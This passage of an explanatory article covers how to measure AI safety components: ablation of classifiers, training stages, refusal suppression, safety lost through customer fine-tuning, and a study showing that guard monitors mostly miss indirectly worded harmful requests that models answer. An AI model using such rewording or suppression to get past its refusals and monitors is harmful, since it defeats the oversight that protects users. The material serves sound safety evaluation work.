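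The definition of "off" would matter just as much for the invented assistant. Without the input classifier, the harness might pass every request to the model, or it might block any request it cannot check. In the second case, it would stop all 100 harmful requests and every harmless one, so removing the classifier would appear to improve safety.

Replacing components also showed why correcting a fault in the arbitrator, or swapping in a much stronger classifier, barely helped. The gateway blocks any prompt its rules do not release, and it blocked 1,330 prompts that the arbitrator had judged harmless. The 152 prompts that a "harmless" verdict could have released were all attacks, so even a perfect arbitrator could not have let through any more legitimate requests.

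Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed 19 layered defences, 16 of which had evaluations that measured contributions by removing or isolating components. None of these evaluations replaced a component with a constant verdict, and only one made clear what happened to a removed component's inputs.

### What each method costs

| Method | Question it answers | Result for T, I and O | Configurations for *k* components | For ten components |
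|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-one-in | What would this part do alone? | 80, 70, 60 | *k* + 1 | 11 |
| Leave-one-out | What would the product lose without it? | 5, 8, 3 | *k* + 1 | 11 |
| Inert substitute | What do its decisions change, with everything around it in place? | 5, 8, 3 | *k* + 1 | 11 |
| Perfect substitute | How much could improving it gain? | 7, 7, 7 | *k* + 1 | 11 |
| Full factorial | How does its effect depend on the other parts? | Interactions of −60, −55 and −42 between pairs | 2 to the power *k* | 1,024 |
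| Exact Shapley value | What share of the credit should it get? | 35.8, 32.3, 24.8 | 2 to the power *k* | 1,024 |

Testing ten components with 1,500 attempts per configuration, which is enough to detect a small effect, takes 16,500 attempts for leave-one-out and about 1.5 million for a full factorial. The factorial can use fewer attempts per configuration because every attempt contributes to the estimate for every component, but it still takes many more attempts in total.

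To save money, a tester can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders. Often the tester can also have the classifiers record their verdicts without acting on them. For the invented assistant, two runs with both classifiers recording, one with the model's safety training and one without, would produce all eight totals. Recording verdicts this way only works for a fixed list of requests, because an adaptive attacker would behave differently in each configuration.

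Asking a language model to predict the effect of removing a component takes even less compute, but is unreliable. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared such predictions with real removals from teams of AI agents. On planning tasks in a Minecraft-based environment, the predictions were wrong in 30–52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success when the reduced team failed. The paper also found that leave-one-out identified the most important agents as effectively as more expensive methods, with between a half and a twelfth of the compute. This finding applies to bottlenecks, which are agents the team could not do without. Overlapping safeguards may have no bottleneck, in which case leave-one-out reveals little about how much each one contributes.

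### A full factorial experiment with five components

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components of an AI agent: tool use, structured reasoning, reflection, memory and planning. Each component is a block of instructions in the agent's prompt. The planning block, for example, tells the agent to work out, before each action, what information it still needs. The main experiment used a small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 100 questions that require several steps of research. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one.

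The agent scored 0.047 with no components, 0.210 with all five and 0.284 with tool use alone. Liu calculated the Shapley values below, and the 32 published scores also give the other two effects:

| Component | Add-one-in | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.237 | +0.183 | +0.177 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.052 | +0.068 | +0.028 |
| Reflection | +0.003 | 0.000 | +0.004 |
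| Memory | +0.028 | −0.044 | −0.016 |
| Planning | −0.037 | −0.003 | −0.029 |

Adding planning lowered the score in 15 of the 16 combinations of the other components, and its Shapley value is negative, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.055 to −0.003. A leave-one-out test would not have shown this harm, because removing planning from the full agent changed the score by only 0.003.

The evidence against memory is much weaker. Removing it from the full agent raised the score by 0.044, but the scores come from a single run of each combination. When Liu ran selected combinations ten times, the full agent averaged 0.177 with memory and 0.170 without it, so the apparent harm disappeared. The finding about planning held up better. The agent did worse with planning in all three pairs of repeated combinations that differ only in that component.

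Some components worked well only together. Adding structured reasoning to tool use lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217, and adding reflection lowered it to 0.212, but adding both brought it back up to 0.271. A developer who added each one separately would conclude that both lower the score and miss how well they combine. The pattern also depends on the task. On a set of maths problems, adding reflection to tool use raised the share of correct answers from 22% to 33%, and adding structured reasoning as well raised it to 43%.

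Liu also tried replacing components with padding, meaningless text of the same length as the real instructions. Agents with padding in place of two components scored 0.031, compared with 0.198 for agents with two real ones. But 0.031 is a typical score for an agent that has no tools, so the padding seems to have replaced the tool instructions too. A better test of planning would have kept tool use and replaced only the planning block.

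These results do not transfer directly to stronger models or to safety. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent scored about 0.40 both with tool use alone and with all five components. Liu measured correct answers, so planning's negative value does not show that planning makes an agent more dangerous. In a team of medical AI agents, Lu and colleagues found that an agent's contribution to diagnostic accuracy often did not match its contribution to ethical behaviour, and that some agents that improved accuracy may have lowered the ethics scores. A safety tester could still reuse the design of Liu's experiment, with attack success as the measure.

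### Declining a request and preventing an action

A component's contribution also depends on which outcome the tester counts. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about 159 cancer trial records by turning each question into a database query. A *scope gate* declines requests outside the system's purpose. A separate guard checks each query before it runs and rejects any that could change the data.

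The researchers tested 36 out-of-scope prompts with the gate on and then off. Twelve asked the system to modify the table, ten were prompt injections, eight asked for clinical advice and six asked for data on individual patients. With the gate on, the system declined all 36 and answered ten legitimate questions. With the gate off, it declined none but still made no changes to the data. The gate's leave-one-out effect is therefore 36 if the tester counts declined requests and zero if the tester counts changes to the database.

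The gate can still be useful despite the zero, because fourteen of the prompts asked for clinical advice or patient data, where the possible harm lies in the answer rather than in a change to the table. With the gate off, the system answered all fourteen with a query. The zero also doesn't show that the guard works, because the guard was on in both runs. The database was read-only too, and the model's instructions told it to write only read-only queries, so any one of these protections might have been enough. A tester could separate their effects by switching off the guard on a disposable, writable copy of the database. Roy Choudhury and colleagues wrote the test prompts alongside the gate, and they rightly call the result a functional check rather than an estimate of real-world safety.

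*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* proposes reporting such results in a *marginal contribution matrix*, with a row for each safety layer, a column for each safety measure, and a leave-one-out effect in each cell. The scope gate's row would have 36 for declined requests and 0 for prevented changes.

The paper planned to fill in the matrix by switching off three layers one at a time: a filter that hides actions the user has no permission for, a check on the details of each action, and a step that asks the user to confirm sensitive ones. It left those runs to future work and instead compared the full system with one that had all three layers off. Without the layers, the system completed 17 of 25 tasks instead of 23, partly because the model no longer received specific error messages that helped it correct its mistakes. It also made two changes to the wrong records. The paper concludes that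 each disabled layer increased its own type of failure without affecting the others, but the test cannot separate the layers' effects because it disabled all three together.

The results also show that the matrix can miss a component's contribution when another component provides the same protection. With the permission filter off, three unauthorised actions reached the application's own backend, which rejected them all. Based on those three actions alone, the filter's cell for unauthorised changes would have been zero, even though the filter works perfectly when it is on. A second matrix of add-one-in effects would show that both the filter and the backend provide this protection.

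### Is removal a fair test?

It may seem odd to judge T by how much it improves the invented assistant without any safeguards, since no responsible company would sell that system. The objection applies most strongly to the Shapley value, because 26.7 of T's 35.8 points come from the orders in which T is added to an unprotected assistant. A developer who would never ship the product without safety training can keep T on and divide only the 13 further requests that the classifiers stop, which gives the input classifier 9 and the output classifier 4. The objection is weaker for leave-one-out tests of the classifiers, because a classifier can stop working and the product then runs without it.

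Removing some components leaves a system that cannot run. Lu and colleagues give the example of the orchestrator, the agent that assigns work to the others. Researchers often score a team without one as zero, which doesn't separate the orchestrator's skill from the team's need for an agent in that role. Removing Liu's tool-use component causes a similar problem, because its instructions include the command for submitting an answer. In a safety test, removing an essential component instead looks like an improvement, because a system that crashes never does anything harmful. Replacing components rather than removing them avoids this problem. When Lu and colleagues changed the model behind each agent, importance was spread much more evenly across teams that had an orchestrator.

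Removing a component may also change how the remaining parts behave. If the output classifier does worse once the input classifier is gone, the product has become less safe, and a leave-one-out test should count the whole loss. But the developer might respond to the removal, perhaps by making the output classifier stricter. If that raised the number of stopped requests from 85 to 89, removing the input classifier would reduce the number stopped by 4 instead of 8, with some extra false refusals. A tester advising on a permanent change should therefore retune the remaining parts before measuring, while one who wants to know the effect of a sudden outage should leave them unchanged.

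A test can also understate a component's contribution if it ends too early. The trial-evidence system can write small reusable programs to work out facts missing from its table. Removing that ability made almost no difference at first, with scores of 77.9% without it and 78.0% with it. But the system uses these programs to learn from experts' corrections, and simulated corrections later raised its score on new questions from 77.9% to 84.9%. A safeguard that learns from past attacks could similarly show little effect if it is tested before it has any attacks to learn from.

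Shapley values do not predict what removing a component will do. T has the highest Shapley value in the example, but removing the input classifier does more damage. Feng and colleagues calculated Shapley values and leave-one-out effects for a group of four language models across 16 combinations of task and method. The correlation between the two measures was 0.66 for the values and 0.42 for the rankings. Leave-one-out effects were nearly always lower, because the other models made up for the missing one. They use leave-one-out to estimate the Shapley value with less computation, but a rank correlation of 0.42 is too weak to rely on when deciding which safeguard matters most.

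The Shapley value is useful for sharing credit, for instance among the teams that built the safeguards. Before removing components, a developer should test that exact removal. With both classifiers off, for example, the assistant stops 13 fewer requests, but adding up their leave-one-out effects predicts a drop of only 11.

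## Separating the base model from its fine-tuning

The invented assistant's tester switched safety training on and off as if it were a classifier. Training changes a real model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so the tester has to compare separate versions of the model, and the result depends on which versions they choose.

### Which versions to compare

| Comparison | What the difference isolates |
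|---|---|
| Pretrained only, then instruction-tuned | The effect of learning to answer requests at all, including harmful ones |
| Instruction-tuned, then safety-trained | What safety training adds, if the rest of the training is the same |
| Safety-trained, then helpful-only | What the finished model's refusals hold back |
| Helpful-only, then given extra training in a dangerous field | How far a determined attacker could raise the model's abilities |

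Developers can make a helpful-only version of a model by leaving refusals out of its training, which shows what safety training added. They can also train a finished model to stop refusing. This shows what someone with the weights could obtain, but the model may keep other effects of its safety training.

Few developers publish every version of a model, but the makers of OLMo 3, a family of open models, released copies from successive stages of training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve of these copies on 436 harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and 1,200 from AILuminate. The Instruct models answer directly, while the Think models, which start from the same pretrained model, write out their reasoning first. The table gives the share of answers that an automated judge marked as unsafe.

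| Latest training stage | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, SORRY-Bench | Think, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 39.0% | 35.4% | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers) | 3.0% | 4.8% | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Preference optimisation (favouring the better of two answers) | 5.3% | 8.9% | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| Reinforcement learning (earning rewards for good answers) | 3.9% | 9.8% | 7.6% | 15.3% |

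Supervised fine-tuning brought nearly all of the improvement, and on AILuminate the later stages undid part of it. A tester who compared only the first and last rows would miss both effects. The small rise on SORRY-Bench from 3.0% to 3.9% may be noise, since a repeat run of the same Instruct model after supervised fine-tuning also gave 3.9%. On AILuminate the repeat gave 5.4%, still far below the final 9.8%.

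Even these copies do not isolate the effect of safety training, because open recipes often mix safety examples with ordinary instructions in a single stage. They also do not show that reasoning makes a model less safe, since the Think models had different training data and objectives as well. Latif and colleagues ran a cleaner test on Qwen3, a family of models whose reasoning a user can switch on and off without changing the weights. Switching it on raised the unsafe rate from 31.7% to 40.8% in the model with 1.7 billion parameters. In the largest model tested, which has 8 billion parameters, the rise from 18.3% to 20.0% was too small to rule out chance. A tester comparing two training stages should therefore use the same reasoning setting for both.

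### Pretrained and weak models as baselines

A pretrained model continues text, so it may respond to a harmful question with more questions or drift to another subject. The 39% for the pretrained OLMo model therefore does not mean that it refused the other 61% of requests. Latif and colleagues also gave it the requests as plain text but used a chat format for the later versions, so the first step in the table changes the format as well as the training. A tester can make the pretrained model more likely to answer by showing it a few harmless questions with answers before each request, and then give every other version the same examples.

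Training also changes what a model can do, and a model that fails at a harmful task can look as if it had refused. VibeThinker-3B, a small model tuned for reasoning, gave no final answer to 435 of the 1,200 AILuminate requests. Of the answers it did give, 18.3% were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the rate to 11.7%, although the model had not refused anything. Latif and colleagues made an OLMo model's output so random that it became gibberish, which reduced its score for fulfilling harmful requests to zero. Testing each version on harmless tasks of similar difficulty would expose both problems.

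The choice of judge can reverse the apparent effect of a training stage. One OLMo variant was trained with reinforcement learning on general tasks. Claude Haiku marked 67% of its answers as unsafe, compared with 50% of the pretrained model's. But the variant appeared slightly safer than the pretrained model when the judge was a GPT model (31% compared with 33%) or Claude Opus (21% compared with 28%).

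### When a system prompt looks like safe weights

A model may refuse because of its training or because a system prompt tells it to. Separating the two takes four runs, with the old and new weights each tested with and without the prompt. In Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1, the same model gave about 90% fewer harmful responses with the consumer site's system prompt. Someone who tested only on that site could easily attribute the whole reduction to the weights.

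Latif and colleagues show how such a mistake could happen during development. They tried to make VibeThinker-3B safer with three training methods, using a system prompt that told the model to assess each request and refuse harmful ones. They kept the prompt during training and validation but removed it for the final test, because people who download a model may run it without the prompt. The test used 200 harmful requests, with eight responses to each.

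GRPO, a standard method, earned the highest average reward in training with the prompt on. With the prompt off, the GRPO model gave unsafe responses 15.2% of the time, compared with 15.4% for the original model. ESPG, the paper's own method, earned less reward in training but reduced the unsafe rate to 9.9%. A developer who looked only at the rewards would have picked the GRPO model, even though its weights had barely become safer.

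These results measure the effect of the new weights without the prompt, which is 5.5 percentage points for ESPG, but not the effect of the prompt itself. Validation used different requests and sampling settings from the final test, and Latif and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not isolate the effect of removing the prompt. The same AI model assigned the training rewards and judged the final test, so part of the improvement may be specific to that judge.

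Outsiders usually cannot run all four combinations on a closed product. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared the chat and API versions of two OpenAI models on eight behaviours, such as referring the user to help. GPT-4o's harmful behaviours were nearly twice as intense through the API as in the chat product. For GPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. The system prompt could explain these gaps, but so could different model versions or other parts of the chat product. Because the direction differed between the models, testers cannot apply a standard correction to convert API results into chat results.

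Open models can have hidden prompts too, since the software that formats a conversation sometimes inserts a default one. The tester should therefore record the exact text that reaches the model.

### Building safety into the pretraining data

Developers can also make a model safer during pretraining by changing the documents it learns from. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compared six versions of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, each pretrained on a different mix of data. It also included four widely used open models, one of them an ordinary SmolLM2, and tested all ten before and after suppressing their refusals. Each of the resulting 20 systems received 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. GPT-5 classified each response as a refusal or not, and its labels closely matched those of two people on a sample of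 200.

| Data recipe | Refusals of harmful prompts after suppression |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered data | Fell |
| Only data rated safe | Fell |
| Safe data, plus unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary text | Fell sharply, from the highest level of any recipe |
| The same, plus labels that mark harmful content | Stayed high, with a small change |
| Safe and rewritten data, plus examples of refusals | Fell less than without the examples |
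| All of these together | Stayed high, with the smallest change |

The model trained on unfiltered data refused some harmful prompts before suppression, so at least some refusals did not come from the safety ingredients in pretraining. Training on rewritten text produced many refusals, but they were easy to suppress. The number of refusals before suppression is therefore a poor measure of their durability. Labels and refusal examples each made refusals more durable, and refusals remained durable when either was removed from the full recipe. A leave-one-out test would therefore understate what each contributes, as it would with overlapping classifiers.

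Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that safety is more robust when it relies on several kinds of training signal, and that training on refusals alone is the most fragile approach. Their results fit the first conclusion but give less support to the second, because none of the six recipes used refusal examples alone. Llama 3.3, GLM-4 and the ordinary SmolLM2 did lose many refusals, but Qwen3 lost none, and these models differ in much more than their safety training.

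The sample is also small, and the study reports no error bars. If a model refuses 40 of 50 harmful prompts, its true refusal rate could be from 67% to 89%. The large falls are probably real, but the ranking of the best recipes is uncertain. The study counted refusals rather than harm. A model that was never trained on the dangerous material might agree to help and then give useless advice, and this test would count that as a safety failure.

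### What remains without refusals

OpenAI tested for that remaining ability before it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Someone running it on their own computer does not have to use OpenAI's classifiers, and OpenAI cannot review their account. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing. They made one version of gpt-oss that almost never refused and trained others further in biology or cybersecurity.

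On the one biology test that asked openly about creating biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer. Experts scored about 20%, and the version trained for biology scored higher. Most of the improvement across the biology tests came from removing refusals and from web browsing, so testing only the released model would have greatly underestimated what its weights could do.

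In cybersecurity, the released model never refused a test question, so refusal training provided no protection. Extra training raised its score on professional-level hacking contests by no more than the margin of error. No version could break into the simulated networks without hints. The model's lack of skill limited the harm, but lack of skill is a poor basis for a lasting safety claim. About a year later, GPT-6 Astra completed a much harder simulated attack in every finished run.

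OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of text in several biology-related parts of gpt-oss's training data. Wallace and colleagues trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability without that reduction, not to refuse. The two models then scored about the same on biology. This suggests the reduction had little effect, although the models may differ in other ways, and halving the text on a subject is a much weaker step than removing it. Even a model that lacks the knowledge might find it in documents a user supplies, which a later section covers.

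OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that even the adversarially trained versions did not reach the company's "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. This result is better evidence about an open model than a refusal rate, because it does not depend on the refusals surviving further training. It is still not a true worst case, because Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

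### Fine-tuning by a customer

Companies often fine-tune a model on their own examples to improve it at a particular job, which can unintentionally make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B separately on each of 12 ordinary datasets and measured how often the resulting models answered harmful requests. Some results on two benchmarks are below.

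| Fine-tuned on | Llama, AdvBench | Llama, HEx-PHI | Qwen, AdvBench | Qwen, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the developer's version) | 0.2% | 4.0% | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| News articles sorted by topic | 0.8% | 5.3% | 0.2% | 6.0% |
| Competition maths | 1.7% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| School science questions | 33.8% | 20.0% | 0.2% | 33.7% |
| Everyday physical reasoning | 40.4% | 37.7% | 67.7% | 57.3% |
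| General instructions | 85.6% | 62.0% | 70.2% | 64.7% |
| Average over all 12 datasets | 23.3% | 22.2% | 18.6% | 30.8% |

The low rate of harmful answers a developer measures is a poor guide to the rate after a customer fine-tunes the model. One Llama model's rate barely changed while another's rose from 0.2% to 85.6%, though neither was fine-tuned on data designed to make it harmful. Testing on a single benchmark may also miss the damage. After training on science questions, Qwen answered fewer of the harmful requests in AdvBench than before, but answered a third of those in HEx-PHI.

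The fine-tuning method may also matter. Most of these models used an *adapter*, a small set of additional weights that the customer trains while leaving the original weights unchanged. (A later section covers merging several adapters.) On four datasets, Aliev and colleagues also retrained all of Llama's weights. The average harmful rate was 21.8% with adapters and 14.6% with full retraining, with nearly the same accuracy on the intended tasks. The size of that gap is doubtful, though, because this comparison gives the adapter version for the science dataset a harmful rate of 8.6%, while the main results put it at 20% or more on all three benchmarks.

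One possible reason for the loss is that models learn refusals as a stock phrase. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that half of Llama-3-8B's responses to harmful requests began with the same four words. In their experiments, models learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence. The researchers argue that later training can easily overwrite such a narrow habit, and that responses explaining the particular danger should last longer.

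Their results support the first part of this argument better than the second. A Mistral model trained on fixed refusals gave harmful responses to 24% of requests, and to 87% after further training on harmless data. With explanations, the rate rose from 11% to 70%. A Qwen model's rate rose from 49% to 75% with fixed refusals and from 29% to 59% with explanations. The models trained on explanations ended up safer, but mostly because they started out safer. Explanations clearly slowed the loss of safety only in a third combination of model and dataset.

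A developer's safety claim may no longer hold after a customer fine-tunes the model, because the claim was about the original weights. The customer needs to repeat the safety tests after each round of fine-tuning, on several benchmarks and with the product's own system prompt. If the developer hosts the fine-tuned model, the developer's classifiers may still catch some of the new failures, but a customer who downloads the weights has to supply that protection.

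### The same weights on two computers

When a model's weights are open, a tester can compare the developer's service with a copy on their own machine. Refusals that persist on the local copy come from the weights.

DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from a Chinese company, became a well-known case in 2025 because its online version avoided politically sensitive questions about China. Censorship is not a safety property in the usual sense, but the same method can locate its source. That January, Fortune ran a small version of R1 on a laptop and found that it answered questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre and President Xi Jinping that the online version would not answer. From this result, someone could easily have concluded that the censorship came from a filter on DeepSeek's website.

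That conclusion would have been mostly wrong, because the model on the laptop had different weights from R1. R1 was too large for the laptop, so Fortune used a *distilled* version, a smaller model from another family that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 questions that R1 censored but three models from OpenAI and Meta treated as acceptable. The censorship persisted when people ran the full R1 privately. The six distilled versions censored at most 0.3% of the same questions. V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored 13%.

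These percentages exaggerate the contrast, since Naseh and colleagues chose the questions because R1 censored them, which fixes R1's rate at 100%. The form of the responses is stronger evidence that the weights are responsible. About 97% of R1's censored responses were stock statements praising or defending China's position, which a filter that only blocks text would not produce. The service also seems to add some censorship, because the official web chats blocked more than the local models did.

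A fair comparison needs the same weights, system prompt and sampling settings on both sides. Matching the model's name is not enough, because *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that companies hosting the same open model can differ in the variant they run and in how much text it accepts. When CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, evaluated DeepSeek V4, it ran the weights itself with the developer's recommended settings and system prompt. It first checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published benchmark scores.

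Outsiders cannot run this experiment on closed models, and *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes the boundary between weights and filters in such systems as opaque. This also complicates comparisons between open and closed models. In a 2025 evaluation, NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights locally, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Any closed model in the American group would have had to run on its provider's service, so some of the gap could come from the provider's filters rather than safer weights.

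## What classifiers add to a model that already refuses

A provider's classifier makes a product safer only when it stops a harmful request that the model would have answered. Developers usually judge a classifier by its *recall*, the share of harmful requests that it flags, but recall counts requests the model would have refused the same as those it would have answered.

### Splitting recall in two

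In the hypothetical assistant with three safeguards, the input classifier flags 70 of the 100 harmful requests. Safety training alone would stop 60 of those 70, so with the output classifier off, the input classifier adds only 10 blocked requests.

Two narrower measures separate these cases:

- *Recall on answered requests* is the share of the requests the model answers that the classifier flags. The assistant's model answers 20, and the classifier flags 10 of them, or 50%.
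- *Recall on refused requests* is the same share among the requests the model refuses. Here it is 60 out of 80, or 75%.

Let *a* be the share of harmful requests that the model answers, *p* the recall on answered requests and *q* the recall on refused ones. Then

overall recall = *a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × *q*,

but the classifier lowers the attack success rate by only *a* × *p*. When a model refuses most requests, *a* is small and the overall figure depends almost entirely on *q*. An overall recall of 70% would also fit a classifier that flags all 20 of the answered requests, or none of them.

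To calculate both measures, a tester sends every request to the model several times with the classifier off and has a judge label each response as an answer or a refusal. The tester then runs the classifier on the same requests, at the threshold the product uses, and works out its recall for each group. An output classifier has to read the actual responses, since two answers to one request can differ. A tester who already has attack success rates with and without the classifier, on the same fixed list of requests, can skip most of this, because

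*p* = 1 − (rate with the classifier) / (rate without it).

### One set of requests in three wordings

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured recall this way on 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. A language model rewrote each request into an indirect, a direct and a blunt version, all asking for the same thing. Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, received every version eight times, and Karne counted a version as answered if the model complied at least once. It answered 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones.

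Karne graded the answers against the original request to test whether indirect requests were simply milder ones that the model was right to answer. Of the 344 requests that the model refused when blunt but answered in a softer wording, two automated graders agreed that 297 had received a harmful answer, and human annotators rated nearly all the answers they saw as harmful. The annotators also agreed in at least 97 of 100 cases that the blunt, direct and indirect versions made the same request. However, they often could not tell direct wording from blunt, so only the contrast between indirect wording and the other two is reliable.

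Karne then ran seven monitors on the same requests. Four are guard classifiers that read the text. The other three use Gemma's internal activations. Two of these are trained probes, and the third, Latent Guard, compares each request's activations with those of known harmful and harmless requests. Karne set each monitor to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless requests from real chats.

| Monitor | Blunt requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged | Recall on refused, indirect | Recall on answered, indirect | Missed, of the 344 |
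|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 15% | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 40% | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 99% | 54% | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 59% | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 94% | 43% | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 99% | 45% | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 87% | 44% | 66% | 24% | 261 |

A classifier can have high overall recall and still add little to a model that already refuses. Llama Guard 3 flagged about 608 of the 647 blunt requests, but the model would have answered only 12 of the 647, and the guard caught 6 of those. Llama Guard 3 caught about 14 of the 340 indirect versions that the model would have answered. The attention probe had the highest recall on indirect requests the model refused, but ranked fifth on those it answered.

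The answered requests might differ from the refused ones in subject as well as in wording. When Karne split the results into eight categories of harm, the four text guards together still caught refused requests more often than answered ones in every category. The pattern also held for the text guards when Qwen3-32B replaced Gemma, although gpt-oss-safeguard then had about the same recall on refused and answered indirect requests.

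Loosening the threshold never removed the gap between the two recalls, but it helped some monitors a great deal. When Karne let WildGuard flag 10% of harmless traffic, it missed 39 of the 344 requests instead of 177. Few products could tolerate that many false refusals. The threshold that flags 1% of harmless traffic also depends on which harmless traffic the tester uses. On a second collection of chats, the same thresholds flagged 2.0–3.6% of harmless requests, and tightening them to get back to 1% made every monitor miss more.

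These results apply to monitors that evaluate the request. An output classifier evaluates the harmful answer itself and might do better. Karne also had to drop 29 requests, mostly about biology, because the rewriting model refused them, so the test provides the least evidence about biology, where providers rely heavily on classifiers.

### Why a second monitor added so little

Developers often run two monitors and block a request if either one flags it. Karne tried all 21 pairs. The best pair missed 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for the best single monitor, but it also flagged 1.8% of harmless requests. At that false-positive rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116. When Karne limited each pair's combined false-positive rate to 1%, none beat the best single monitor. Averaging the two monitors' scores helped one pair, which missed 133. A stack of all seven monitors missed 184,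 more than the best single monitor.

Karne attributes this to the monitors missing the same requests. Fifteen of the 21 pairs did miss more together than independent failures would predict, but the shared false-positive limit seems to matter more. At a 1% limit, the best pair missed 163 requests and the single monitor missed 153. Independent failures would have produced 149 misses, so two unrelated monitors would have barely improved on the single one, because sharing the limit forces both to use stricter thresholds. The overlap matters more when each monitor has its own 1% threshold, where independent failures would have produced about 79 misses and the actual number was 108.

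### The cue that model and monitors share

The larger overlap is between each monitor and the model. Karne looked for its cause in the activations of both. The difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless text gives a "harm direction", and a request's position along it gives a harm score. In Gemma, this score rose as the wording got blunter. The 344 requests scored 3.8 standard deviations lower in the wording that Gemma answered than in the blunt wording. Scores inside Qwen3Guard followed the same pattern, so softer wording made both the model's refusal and the guard's flag less likely.

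Karne also changed the guard's activations directly. Qwen3Guard flagged 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. It flagged 91% when Karne left the text unchanged but added half of the average shift in activations between an indirect and a blunt version. A random change of the same size had almost no effect, while a shift calculated only from harmless requests raised the figure to 70%. The last result is the most telling, because harmless requests contain nothing for the guard to detect except how bluntly they are phrased. Karne tested only one guard and describes the result as consistent with the explanation, not proof of it.

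### Retraining the guard, and what it cost

If wording misleads the guard, training it on the same request in several wordings should help. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the remaining 197, resetting the threshold to 1% each time. The table shows recall on the held-out answered requests, false positives on two kinds of harmless request, and average recall on 24 benchmarks that Karne had not used in training.

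| Added training data | Recall on answered requests | Harmless, indirect wording: flagged | Harmless, alarming words: flagged | Recall on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests, original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests, three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, three wordings each | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
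| The same, with extra harmless requests that contain alarming words and a penalty for changing verdicts on harmless text | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

Despite its apparent lead, the guard in the third row tends to flag harmless requests that are worded indirectly, because every indirect request in its training data was harmful. Adding harmless requests in all three wordings to the training data largely fixed this. A smaller problem remained with harmless requests that contain an alarming word, such as how to kill a Python process. Even the last version flags these twelve times as often as the original guard did.

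Training a guard on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the obvious way to reduce false positives, can sharply lower its recall. When Karne added 1,350 such requests from a standard benchmark to the data in the second row, recall on answered requests dropped from 42% to 4%. The added requests are mostly indirect, and the guard learned to classify indirect requests as safe.

The 89% is probably optimistic for a real product, because the training and test requests came from the same benchmarks and the same rewriting process. On the unfamiliar benchmarks, that version gained 11 percentage points rather than 65.

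### Two classifiers that shared 23% of their errors

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, are more hopeful about combining classifiers. Their system, GuardChain, checks a request first with fixed text patterns, then with a statistical classifier that needs little compute and works mainly from word and character frequencies, and finally with a small neural network, Mamba-130M. On a test set of 5,924 prompts, one of the statistical classifiers and Mamba shared only 23% of their errors. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of classifier fail on largely different inputs and can compensate for each other's errors.

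GuardChain's test differs from Karne's in three ways that make overlap less likely or less visible. Its two classifiers work on very different principles, whereas most of Karne's monitors are language models or depend on the activations of one. Its training and test prompts came from the same nine collections, shuffled together. Most importantly, the test included no protected model, so the 23% includes errors on prompts that a model would have refused as well as prompts it would have answered. Two classifiers could have few errors in common overall and still miss the same requests that a model would answer.

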